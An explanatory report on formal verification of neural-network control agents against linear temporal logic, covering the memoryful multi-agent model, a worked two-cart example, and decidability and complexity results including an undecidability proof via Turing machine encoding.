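# Verifying systems of neural agents against linear temporal logic under partial observation and non-determinism

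## Background: neural agents, model checking and temporal logic

A neural agent is a program that observes its surroundings, feeds the observation to a trained neural network and carries out the action that the network computes. Such a program might steer an aircraft, balance a pole on a cart or bring down a lunar lander. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by computer, that a system has a stated property in every situation its model allows. For one or more neural agents, the property might be that they always avoid danger or eventually reach a goal, even though they see only part of their environment and it may respond to an action in several ways. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presented the first framework for verifying several agents with memory against full linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for describing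 properties that unfold over time.

### Agents in a closed loop

An agent and its environment form a closed loop. Each action changes the environment, which alters the agent's next observation, and that observation determines the next action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Verification begins after training, so the policy is fixed.

The agent may have only partial observation, meaning that its input omits some of the environment's state. In the Cart Pole task, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In the version Hosseini and colleagues used, the agent receives the cart's position and the pole's angle but not the speed of either. The environment may also be non-deterministic, meaning that the same state and action can lead to several next states, as happens with wind in their Lunar Lander task. The model assigns no probabilities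 to the gusts, and a property is proved only if it holds for every possible gust.

Most work on verifying neural networks examines one prediction at a time, without modelling the network's interaction with its environment. A typical property is local robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the output in a harmful way. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The network should never choose "forward", whatever small errors the robot's sensors make. Existing tools can check this without a model of the room. But the survey's authors also warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in a collision, because small errors compound over a long run. All but one of the formal methods they compare check only a single step.

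Verifying a property of a neural network doesn't necessarily show that the system it controls is safe, as aircraft collision avoidance illustrates. ACAS Xu gives turn advisories to unmanned aircraft, and its designers proposed replacing its very large lookup table with 45 small neural networks. One much-studied property of these networks is that they command a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Whether the aircraft misses the intruder also depends on how fast it turns and what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the whole loop under the generous assumptions that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly and the intruder flew in a straight line. Their method usually found a near mid-air collision in under a minute of computing time. In one case,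 the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving clear.

### ReLU networks, with and without memory

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants and applies a simple function to each result. In the work discussed here, that function is nearly always the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In a feed-forward network, the numbers pass through the layers once, from input to output, and the same input always gives the same output.

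Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, gives a network with three ReLU units that computes the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first adds x₁ − x₂ if x₁ is larger, and nothing otherwise. The network therefore equals x₁ where x₁ is larger and x₂ elsewhere, so it is linear on each of two regions. Every ReLU network divides its inputs into regions like this, because once we fix which units are on (positive input) and which are off, only weighted sums and constants remain. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, call a function piecewise linear if its inputs divide into regions on each of which it is linear up to a constant. A network with n ReLU units has at most 2ⁿ combinations of on and off,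 so it has finitely many pieces, but for n = 100 this bound is a 31-digit number.

A second network from Bollig, built like the first but with less tidy weights, shows how this structure helps a verifier. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it appears to compute the maximum with a small error. Working out the linear piece that contains the last two inputs gives the error for infinitely many inputs at once, which further sampling cannot do. On that piece the output is −0.0048x₁ + 0.9972x₂ + 0.07, so the error keeps growing with x₂, and for (4, 1000) the network falls short of the true maximum by about 2.7. Exact methods use this structure by passing the pieces to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

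A recurrent network has memory. It carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023), in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, write a recurrent layer as

h⁽ᵗ⁾ = ReLU(Wₓ x⁽ᵗ⁾ + Wₕ h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ + b),

where x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input at step t, h⁽ᵗ⁾ is the new hidden state, Wₓ and Wₕ are tables of weights and b is a list of constants. The term with h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ lets earlier inputs influence the present output.

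Memory can help an agent that observes only part of the state. Suppose two carts are at the same position with their poles at the same angle, but one is rolling left and the other right. A feed-forward network that receives only position and angle produces the same output for both. A recurrent network can retain the previous position and use the change in position to infer the cart's velocity. Memory also makes verification harder, because two runs may reach the same physical state and then diverge if their hidden states differ. The analysis must therefore track the network's hidden state as well as the cart's physical state.

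### Model checking and testing

Model checking determines whether a model of a system satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the desired property. If the specification fails, the method normally also supplies a counterexample, a run that violates it. In the classical setting the model has finitely many states, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the checker as exploring every possible execution. Neural agents can't be checked state by state, because positions, speeds and hidden states are real numbers and even a small region contains infinitely many of them. The checker has to reason about whole sets of states at once, which piecewise linearity makes practical.

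Testing runs the system on chosen or random cases. It can find faults, but it can't show that untested cases are safe. Bak and Tran measured how often random simulation finds failures in ACAS Xu, which they already knew to be unsafe. For each of two kinds of encounter, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch found 17.07 unsafe runs on average. When they started at different altitudes and the vertical gap was closing, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe runs in 150 million. A tester who ran a single batch of the second kind would most likely have seen no failures. The simulations also missed whole families of failures. In the unsafe runs of the second kind, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the closed-loop analysis found a collision at 964 feet per second.

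In the same study, Bak and Tran also proved that no collision occurs when the aircraft's speed is restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof covers a version of the system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks, and it still assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. A proof by model checking always applies to the model, not directly to the original system, but a counterexample is easier to confirm because an engineer can replay it on the original system, as Bak and Tran did.

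### Linear temporal logic

A specification for a closed loop has to describe behavior over time. LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs, describes single paths, where a path is one infinite run of the system, listed step by step. Its simplest formulas are conditions on one state. For neural agents, these are linear inequalities, such as "the cart's position is at most 10". The usual connectives ("and", "or", "not") combine formulas, and five temporal operators specify when they must hold.

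| Operator | Symbol | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | ◯φ | φ holds at the next step | ◯(speed ≤ 2): one step from now the robot moves at no more than 2 m/s |
| Always | □φ | φ holds now and at every later step | □(distance ≥ 500): the two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other |
| Eventually | ◇φ | φ holds now or at some later step | ◇(height ≤ 0): the drone lands at some point |
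| Until | ψ U φ | φ holds now or later, and ψ holds at every step before that | (speed ≤ 250) U (altitude ≥ 10,000): the aircraft stays at or below 250 knots until it reaches 10,000 feet, and it does reach them |
| Release | ψ R φ | φ holds up to and including the first step at which ψ holds, or forever if ψ never does | (gap ≤ 0) R (speed ≤ 0.1): the robot arm moves slowly until its safety door has closed, and for good if the door never closes |

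The system satisfies a formula if every path from every initial state satisfies it. A system can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. For example, if, depending on the wind, some flights land and others stay in the air forever, the system satisfies neither "eventually lands" nor "never lands".

Formulas that concern a fixed number of steps are called bounded. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, use the example of a cart that must be within 10 units of the start of its track after five steps, which is the operator "next" applied five times: ◯⁵(x ≤ 10). A deadline makes "until" bounded as well. "φ within two steps, and ψ before then" is shorthand for

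φ ∨ (ψ ∧ ◯φ) ∨ (ψ ∧ ◯ψ ∧ ◯◯φ),

where ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Without a deadline, "always", "eventually", "until" and "release" all concern the infinite future, and formulas that contain them are unbounded. No algorithm can settle every unbounded question about these systems.

Specifications also differ in what it takes to refute them. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so a finite run can refute it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and only an infinite run can refute it, because the good thing could still happen after any finite wait. Manganaris and colleagues describe an office robot that must never enter the conference room while it is occupied, must visit the break room at least once and must keep returning to two offices forever. The first requirement is a safety property, because a recording of the robot entering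 the occupied room refutes it, while the break room visit is a liveness property that no finite recording can refute. "Until" combines the two kinds. The climbing aircraft in the table can break its rule by speeding at 8,000 feet, or by staying below 10,000 feet forever even if it never speeds. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, because "lands within 20 steps" is settled after 20 steps. This makes bounded formulas much easier to check, but the result doesn't cover what happens after the deadline.

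### What a verdict is worth

A verification method is sound if every verdict it returns is correct, though it may return Unknown instead of a verdict. It is complete for a class of problems if it always reaches a verdict on them. A method that always returns Unknown is sound but useless, so in practice it matters how often a sound method returns Unknown and how long a complete one takes.

Finding exactly which states a system can reach takes a lot of computation, so many sound methods use an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all of those states and possibly others. Suppose a robot can end up 2 to 3 meters or 5 to 6 meters from a wall, and the method computes only the range from 2 to 6. If the only danger is within 1 meter of the wall, this range is enough to prove the robot safe. If the danger is instead a hole in the floor at 4 meters, the robot is still safe, but the method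 cannot prove it. Any counterexample at 4 meters would be spurious, because no real run reaches that point. Over-approximation can therefore prove safety, but an apparent violation needs further checking.

Closed loops make this worse because any surplus the method adds at one step becomes part of the starting set for the next. Marzari and colleagues note that the resulting imprecision grows with the length of the run. Splitting the set into smaller pieces restores precision, but in the worst case the amount of computation grows exponentially. In the 2021 article, Akintunde and colleagues instead chose an exact method, accepting more computation to avoid false alarms.

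### From one memoryless agent to several with memory

The work leading to the 2025 framework gradually removed simplifying assumptions. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) studied a single feed-forward agent that saw the full state of a deterministic environment, and checked only whether the system could reach an unwanted state. A year later, Akintunde and colleagues gave the agent a recurrent network and partial observation, and checked bounded LTL formulas without nested temporal operators. Akintunde and colleagues (2021), in a journal article that extended a 2020 conference paper, allowed non-determinism but returned to a memoryless agent, with specifications in a bounded form of computation tree logic (CTL). CTL adds "on all paths" and "on some path" to the temporal operators, so it can express that the robot always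 has some way back to its charger, which LTL cannot (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, 2026). Also in 2020, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, studied several agents that perceived through neural networks but chose actions by conventional control logic. Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024) extended the study of neural-symbolic agents to arbitrarily many agents in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*. In 2023, Hosseini and Lomuscio combined a recurrent agent with a non-deterministic environment and gave the first sound algorithm for proving an unbounded "always" about such a system. In an interview that year with SAIL (2023), the Imperial College research group where the work was done, Hosseini gave a moon rover as an example of a machine that needs memory, and added that verification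 did not yet scale to anything so complex. The 2025 framework of Hosseini and colleagues allows several agents with memory and arbitrary LTL formulas, bounded or not. The largest networks in its experiments have two recurrent layers of 32 units each.

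## The model: several agents that each see part of a changing world

Hosseini and colleagues call their model a memoryful neural multi-agent system (MN-MAS). It specifies one step of the closed loop for any number of agents, and a run repeats that step forever. An example with two carts, invented for this report, illustrates each definition.

### Two carts in the wind

Two carts stand on the same straight track. One has its target at position +1 and the other at −1. Let e be a cart's signed distance from its own target, positive when the cart is to the right of the target and negative when it is to the left. At each step the cart observes e and moves by −0.5e, which in still air would halve the distance. Wind then shifts the cart by some amount w between −0.1 and 0.1, so the new distance is

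e′ = e − 0.5e + w = 0.5e + w.

The wind can push the two carts differently, and neither cart observes the other. Each cart starts within 0.4 of its target, so initially |e| ≤ 0.4. A network with two ReLU units computes the policy −0.5e exactly, because −0.5e = 0.5 ReLU(−e) − 0.5 ReLU(e).

### One step of the system

The environment's state at step t is a list of real numbers, x⁽ᵗ⁾. With s agents, numbered i = 1, …, s, three equations take the system from one step to the next:

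oᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = oᵢ(x⁽ᵗ⁾)

(aᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, hᵢ⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾) = rᵢ(oᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾, hᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾)

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ∈ τ(x⁽ᵗ⁾, a₁⁽ᵗ⁾, …, aₛ⁽ᵗ⁾)

Each agent receives an observation, and its network turns the observation and the hidden state into an action and a new hidden state. The agents' actions together then affect how the environment changes.

| Part of the model | Symbol | Two carts |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state | x | (e₁, e₂) |
| Initial states | X⁽⁰⁾ | e₁ and e₂ both between −0.4 and 0.4 |
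| Observation function | oᵢ | oᵢ(x) = eᵢ |
| Policy | rᵢ | aᵢ = −0.5eᵢ, with no hidden state |
| Transition relation | τ | all pairs (e₁ + a₁ + w₁, e₂ + a₂ + w₂) with w₁ and w₂ between −0.1 and 0.1 |

Agent i receives its observation from a function oᵢ, so the same state always produces the same observation. *Perseus* (2011), a paper on planning under partial observation, distinguishes two reasons why an agent may not know the state: several states can give the same sensor reading, and a noisy sensor can give different readings of the same state. An observation function covers the first case directly. It can also cover noise if we make the sensor's error part of the environment. For example, if a cart's sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05, we include the error n in the state, let τ pick a new n at every step and define the observation as e + n. The cart then moves by −0.5(e + n), and its next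 distance is 0.5e − 0.5n + w, so the faulty sensor has the same effect as up to 0.025 of extra wind.

In its most general form, a policy maps the whole sequence of observations so far to an action. The recurrent function rᵢ computes such a policy without storing the sequence, because the hidden state hᵢ retains information from earlier observations. An agent with no hidden state is memoryless, like the two carts. Hosseini and colleagues used ordinary recurrent networks in their experiments, but the definition also fits other architectures with memory, such as the state-space model Mamba.

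The transition relation τ returns a set of possible next states, and the symbol ∈ means that any member of the set may come next. Suppose the first cart is at 0.4 and the second is on target. They move by −0.2 and 0, so the first can end up anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second anywhere from −0.1 to 0.1. On a graph with e₁ and e₂ as axes, the possible next states fill a square. If the same gust always hit both carts, τ would return only a diagonal of that square, since both distances would shift by the same amount. The relation can therefore represent how uncertainties depend on each other, but not how likely each outcome is, so modelling the wind as random requires a different kind of model.

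Non-determinism can also represent a fixed but unknown quantity. If the track might slope slightly, we can add the slope to the state, give it a range of initial values and have τ leave it unchanged. A proof then covers every slope in the range, but it doesn't have to cover a slope that changes during a run.

Stacking the agents' observations, actions and hidden states into single lists o, a and h gives a compact description of the whole loop. From the joint state (x, h), the system can move to any member of

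F(x, h) = {(x′, h′) : x′ ∈ τ(x, a)}, where (a, h′) = r(o(x), h).

Only x′ varies within this set. The new hidden state h′ depends on the observations already made, so a gust affects an agent's memory only after the agent observes its effect.

### Paths and formulas

A path is an infinite sequence x⁽⁰⁾, h⁽⁰⁾, x⁽¹⁾, h⁽¹⁾, … in which each joint state is a possible successor of the one before. It doesn't need to list observations or actions, because x and h determine them. If the first cart starts at 0.4 and the wind always pushes it right as hard as possible, its distances along the path are 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225, …, approaching 0.2 from above.

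The specification language is LTL over the reals. Its basic conditions have the form c·x ≤ d, which means that a weighted sum of the state's coordinates is at most some constant. The carts are at positions 1 + e₁ and −1 + e₂, so the gap between them is 2 + e₁ − e₂. The requirement that they never come within less than 1 of each other is therefore

□(e₂ − e₁ ≤ 1).

Neither cart observes this quantity, but a specification can refer to anything in the environment's state, observed or not. By default it can't refer to hidden states, although Hosseini and colleagues note that adding them would be trivial. A specification can express absolute values by combining conditions, since |e₁| ≤ 0.5 means e₁ ≤ 0.5 and −e₁ ≤ 0.5. Straight-line distance in a plane is not linear, so in their multi-agent experiment Hosseini and colleagues added the horizontal and vertical distances between an agent and a landmark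 instead.

Earlier versions of the language were narrower. In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues allowed a condition to compare one coordinate with another or with a constant, but not to use a weighted sum, so the gap requirement would have needed an extra coordinate to hold the difference e₂ − e₁. Their language could join conditions with "or" but not with "and", because their procedure needed the negation of each condition in a convenient form.

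We evaluate a formula at a given step of a path, and its temporal operators count from that step. For the system to satisfy a formula, Hosseini and colleagues require it to hold at step 0 of every path, whatever the initial environment state and hidden state. For example, ◇(|e₁| ≤ 0.1) requires the first cart to come within 0.1 of its target at some point. In changeable wind it would usually do so quickly. But on the path with a constant push to the right, the distance never falls to 0.2, so the system doesn't satisfy the formula, however unlikely that wind is.

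The definition considers only infinite paths, so if τ returns an empty set somewhere, the check excludes any run that gets stuck there. This modelling mistake could make a dangerous system appear safe by excluding the runs that go wrong. The carts can't get stuck, because τ always returns a full square of next states.

### Why everything is piecewise linear

Hosseini and colleagues assume that finitely many linear inequalities, joined by "and" and "or", can express the transition relation, the observation functions, the policies and the sets of initial states. The carts meet this assumption because each cart's possible next distances are those with e′ ≤ 0.5e + 0.1 and e′ ≥ 0.5e − 0.1. Using "or" allows definitions with several pieces. For example, y = |e| means that either e ≥ 0 and y = e, or e ≤ 0 and y = −e. A network that scores several actions and takes the one with the highest score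 can be expressed the same way, with one piece for each action.

The model doesn't allow multiplying two varying quantities. It can include an unknown slope that adds a constant push, but not an unknown motor strength k that turns the cart's move into −k·e, because both k and e vary. The model also excludes trigonometric functions, which occur in the physics of the tasks Hosseini and colleagues tested. Hosseini and colleagues replaced these functions with piecewise linear approximations and call the assumption "insignificant", partly because such approximations can be made as precise as one likes.

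A property that holds narrowly when θ replaces sin θ could fail under the original physics, however small the difference, so a proof that uses the approximation may not carry over. For angles up to 0.2 radians, sin θ differs from θ by less than 0.0014. If the model non-deterministically adds an error of up to 0.0014 in either direction to θ, every path of the original system is also a path of the model, so any formula proved for the model holds for the original. However, some counterexamples may be spurious. Hosseini and colleagues report no such error margin for their experiments, so their proofs apply to the approximated tasks.

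### An earlier model with finitely many outcomes

In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues used a simpler model, which they called a neural agent operating on a non-deterministic environment system (NANES). It has one memoryless agent and no observation function, so the agent's policy takes the environment's state itself as input. They still describe the environment as partially observable, but in the formal model the agent knows the state but not which outcome will follow its action.

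In a NANES, each action also has at most b possible next states, for some fixed number b, so a finite set of MILP constraints can represent every branch. In the Frozen Lake example, an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice. When it tries to move in one direction, it may go that way or slide to the left or right of it, so b = 3.

The limit on outcomes is less natural for a continuous quantity. Their other example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. After the advice "do not descend", a pilot who isn't yet complying may accelerate at any rate from g/4 to g/3, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The model keeps only three of these rates: g/4, 7g/24 and g/3. A proof doesn't cover a pilot who accelerates at a rate in between. The same simplification would reduce the carts' wind to −0.1, 0 and 0.1. A cart on its target could then move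 only to −0.1, 0 or 0.1, and the verifier would miss a hole in the track at 0.05. In an MN-MAS the wind can take any real value in its range. Hosseini and Lomuscio had already dropped the limit in 2023, for a single recurrent agent.

Memory can also be stored outside the agent, as in VerticalCAS. The system chooses among nine networks according to its previous advice, which a memoryless agent can't store, so Akintunde and colleagues put that advice in the environment's state. This makes no difference to the verifier, which has to track the stored value in either case.

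### What partial observation changes

Partial observation limits the information an agent can act on, but the verifier works with the complete joint state (x, h). Once training has fixed the policy, the action rᵢ(oᵢ(x), hᵢ) is a function of that state, and it is piecewise linear because both rᵢ and oᵢ are. Full observation is the special case in which oᵢ returns the state unchanged. Observing less does not by itself make a memoryless cart harder to verify. But partial observation makes it much harder to determine whether any successful policy exists, because the search must track every state consistent with the agent's observations, as in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007).

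In the experiments of Hosseini and colleagues, the agents mainly lack information about speed. The Pendulum agent observes the position of the pendulum's free end but not how fast it is swinging. The Lunar Lander agent observes the craft's coordinates, its angle and whether each leg touches the ground. In Simple Spread, the multi-agent task, every agent observes the positions of all the agents and landmarks. The model allows agents that can't observe one another, like the two carts, but this experiment didn't include any.

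### Look-alike states and the price of memory

Partial observation can make it harder for an agent to choose a good move. Suppose a cart's sensor measures only the distance |e| to the target, not which side the cart is on. The observation is the same at e = 0.4 and e = −0.4, so a memoryless cart has to make the same move a in both cases. Its next position relative to the target is 0.4 + a + w in one case and −0.4 + a + w in the other, where w is the gust. If a is zero or positive, a gust of 0.1 can carry the cart on the right to 0.5 or beyond. If a is zero or negative, a gust of −0.1 can carry the cart on the left to −0.5 or beyond. Whatever move the cart has learned, it can end at least 0.5 from the target in one of the two cases. The original cart, which also observes the side, ends within 0.3 in both.

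The survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem perceptual aliasing. In its example, an office robot is looking for a printer, and two places that require different moves both look like "hall" to it. With any deterministic policy that ignores the past, the robot takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer.

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives the exact condition under which aliasing does harm. A policy that depends only on the current observation can always choose a valid action if and only if, for every observation, all the states that could have produced it share at least one valid action. Suppose a move is valid if it keeps the cart within 0.45 of its target whatever the wind does. At 0.4 the cart must then move left by between 0.05 and 0.75, and at −0.4 it must move right by the same amount. No move does both, so no memoryless policy can meet the limit. If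 we relax the limit to 0.5, standing still is the only move that is valid in both states.

Choosing at random can replace memory. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) describes a small system with two states that look the same to the agent but require different actions. An agent that picks between the actions at random eventually reaches its goal with probability 1. This doesn't help when every path must satisfy the formula, because the paths include one in which every random choice is wrong. Policies in an MN-MAS are deterministic in any case.

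Memory helps a cart work out which side it started on. Suppose a recurrent cart stores its first reading, 0.4, and then moves 0.2 to the right as a test. If it started on the right, its distance grows to between 0.5 and 0.7. If it started on the left, its distance shrinks to between 0.1 and 0.3. These ranges don't overlap, so the cart can tell which side it started on by comparing the new reading with the stored one, whatever the wind did. A memoryless cart can't make this comparison, so it can't tell whether a reading of 0.2 follows a test move from the left or is its first reading on the right.

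The cart makes its first move without knowing the side, so the test may leave it 0.7 from the target. From the second move on, it can use the original rule again, which brings it back to within 0.45 of the target at the next step. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a related result for environments that respond according to fixed probabilities. An agent that performs close to the optimum on a suitable range of prediction tasks must have a memory that separates histories with clearly different futures.

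For the verifier, this memory is additional state. The two original carts have a joint state of two numbers, or four if each cart also stores its previous reading. Trained networks add far more. One of the Cart Pole policies that Hosseini and colleagues verified has two recurrent layers of 16 units, so the verifier must track 32 hidden numbers as well as the four that describe the cart and pole. In Simple Spread with four agents, each agent has two recurrent layers of eight units, which makes 64 hidden numbers alongside eight coordinates for the agents' positions. Each hidden number is also the output of a ReLU unit, which may be on or off at every step.

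## What can and cannot be decided

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if a single algorithm answers every instance correctly in finitely many steps. Here, each instance asks whether a given system satisfies a given formula. Hosseini and colleagues proved that this problem is decidable for bounded formulas, where the practical question is how long the answer takes, but undecidable for LTL as a whole. No single algorithm can answer correctly for every system and unbounded formula, although many individual systems have short proofs.

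### Bounded formulas

Because the model is piecewise linear, we can check whether c·x ≤ d holds after t steps by solving a set of constraints. The set contains the constraints on the initial state, t copies of the constraints for one step, each with new variables, and c·x > d for the last state. Any solution is a path that violates the requirement, and if there is no solution, the requirement holds. The number of variables grows in proportion to t, and existing algorithms can always determine whether such constraints have a solution.

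Hosseini and colleagues state, as a lemma without proof, that if φ and ψ are decidable for a system, so are their combinations using "and", "or" and "not". But the separate verdicts on φ and ψ don't always decide the combination. For example, the first cart starts anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, so some paths violate e₁ ≤ 0 and others violate e₁ ≥ 0, yet every path satisfies "e₁ ≤ 0 or e₁ ≥ 0". "Not" has the same problem, because a system can fail both a formula and its negation. The theorem still holds if we search for a violation of the whole formula at once. To do this, we negate the formula, push "not" inward until it applies only to single inequalities, and look for one path that satisfies the result.

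Decidability depends on all the functions involved being piecewise linear. Bollig translates questions about ReLU networks into linear real arithmetic, a language of statements about real numbers that allows addition, comparison, "for all" and "there is", but no multiplication of one variable by another. An algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true. If the networks may also use smooth functions such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, or a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the translation needs exponentials and multiplication between variables. Whether that richer language is decidable is Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig lists as unsolved.

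### How hard the bounded questions are

In 2021, Akintunde and colleagues showed that verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete for a NANES, their model with one memoryless agent and at most b outcomes per action. Bounded safety requires that no unsafe state occurs in the first k steps. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Here the certificate is a run of k steps that reaches an unsafe state. "Complete" means that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

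The hardness comes from the fact that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the standard puzzle, which Bollig uses, we have to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every clause, such as "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. A network that adds up these expressions outputs the number of true clauses. For each variable, it also computes ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5, which is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so a condition on the outputs can rule out values in between. Determining whether the network can output the full number of clauses then means solving the puzzle. One step of a closed loop is enough for this, so even k = 1 is hard.

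A solver may find a violation of a coNP-complete property quickly, but proving that none exists can mean ruling out exponentially many combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. Solvers often eliminate most of these combinations early, but they are not guaranteed to. Hosseini and colleagues give no complexity class for an MN-MAS, but the same reasoning places bounded LTL in coNP if the formula writes out each step with "next", because a counterexample is still a single path whose constraints grow in proportion to the number of steps. Memory, extra agents and continuous wind add constraints but do not move the problem into a harder class.

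Branching specifications do appear to be harder. Akintunde and colleagues define bounded CTL by the grammar

φ ::= α | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | EXᵏφ | AXᵏφ,

where α is a strict linear inequality on the state, EXᵏφ means that φ holds after k steps on some path, and AXᵏφ means that it does so on all paths. Other operators are abbreviations. "φ at each of the next k steps, on all paths" is AX¹φ ∧ … ∧ AXᵏφ. "φ within k steps, on all paths" needs nesting, because different paths may reach φ at different times:

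AFᵏφ = AX¹(φ ∨ AFᵏ⁻¹φ), with AF¹φ = AX¹φ.

The inequalities are strict so that their negations, which the algorithm uses to search for a violation, are non-strict. A MILP solver cannot handle strict inequalities, but it accepts e ≥ 0.1, the negation of e < 0.1.

For example, suppose the carts' wind takes only the values −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The formula AX¹EX¹(|e₁| < 0.1) requires that, whatever the first gust, some second gust brings the first cart within 0.1 of its target. It holds because the cart is within 0.3 after one step, its own move then brings it within 0.15, and a suitable gust can bring it within 0.1. The formula AX¹AX¹(|e₁| < 0.1), which requires every second gust to do so, fails because two gusts to the right can take the cart from 0.4 to 0.3 and then to 0.25.

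Akintunde and colleagues proved that verifying bounded CTL is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but unlimited time. A typical example is deciding whether one player in a game of fixed length has a reply to everything the other does. Their proof encodes statements such as "for every X₁ there is an X₂ such that all clauses are true". The state has one coordinate per variable, which is −1 until the variable has a value. At each step the agent selects the first variable without a value, and the environment sets it to 0 or 1. Once every variable has a value, the network counts the true clauses. The specification uses AX for each "for every" and EX for each "there is", so it holds exactly when the statement is true.

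A single run is enough to refute a bounded safety property. To refute AX¹EX¹φ, we need a first step after which every possible second step violates φ. For formulas with longer alternations of A and E, the counterexample is a large tree of runs.

Akintunde and colleagues give an upper bound of coNEXPTIME for the problem, which means that a "no" answer has a certificate that may be exponentially long. Their algorithm turns the negated formula into one MILP. Each "on all paths" operator in the negated formula requires a copy of the remaining constraints for each of the b outcomes, so k nested operators can produce bᵏ copies. Three outcomes and ten nested operators can produce 59,049 copies, and solving the program can take time exponential in its size. The negation of a bounded safety property contains only "on some path" operators, so its program stays small. The upper and lower bounds do not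 settle the exact complexity of bounded CTL.

The limit of b outcomes matters for the MILP but not for decidability. Bounded CTL remains decidable even when the wind can take any value in a range, because formulas in linear real arithmetic can alternate "for all" and "there is" over real numbers.

### A Turing machine in the digits of a number

Akintunde and colleagues also proved that unbounded verification is undecidable, even with one memoryless agent, a deterministic environment and a formula that only requires something to happen eventually. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer with a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and finitely many internal states. At each step, the internal state and the symbol under the head determine what the head writes, whether it moves left or right, and the next internal state.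 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine eventually halts. If closed loops can simulate every Turing machine, an algorithm that verified all closed loops would solve this halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The imitation stores the machine in four numbers (q, l, s, r). The number q identifies the internal state, and s is the symbol under the head, which is 0, 1 or 2, with 0 for a blank cell. The decimal digits of l list the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and those of r list the symbols to its right. Suppose the tape reads 1 2 1 2 0 1 and the head is on the third cell. Then l = 0.21, s = 1 and r = 0.201. If the machine's rule is to write 2 and move right, three calculations carry it out:

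1. The new symbol becomes the first digit on the left: l′ = (2 + 0.21)/10 = 0.221.
2. The first digit on the right becomes the symbol under the head: s′ = ⌊10 × 0.201⌋ = 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number.
3. The remaining digits on the right move up one place: r′ = 10 × 0.201 − 2 = 0.01.

A move to the left swaps the roles of l and r. If the halting state has the highest number, N, the machine halts exactly when the system satisfies ◇(q > N − 1).

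In one version of the proof, the agent always outputs the same action and the environment performs these calculations. In the other, the agent's network performs them and the environment copies the action into its state. The network has no memory in either version, but the loop returns each result as the next input, so the environment's state acts as memory. That state has only four coordinates, so the problem remains undecidable even for systems with few state variables.

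### The dispute over rounding down

Multiplying by 10 or 0.1 is linear, and choosing a rule means distinguishing finitely many combinations of q and s. Rounding down is the difficult step. Akintunde and colleagues give a small ReLU network that is supposed to compute ⌊x⌋ for every x from 0 up to 3. Hosseini and colleagues reject this construction in a footnote, and they are right that no ReLU network can compute ⌊x⌋ on the whole range, because ReLU networks are continuous and ⌊x⌋ jumps at 1 and 2.

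However, the proof uses only part of the range. The tape contains only the digits 0, 1 and 2, so 10r is one of these digits plus a fraction of at most 0.222…. It therefore always lies in [0, 0.3), [1, 1.3) or [2, 2.3), and a continuous function can rise from one whole number to the next in the gaps between these intervals.

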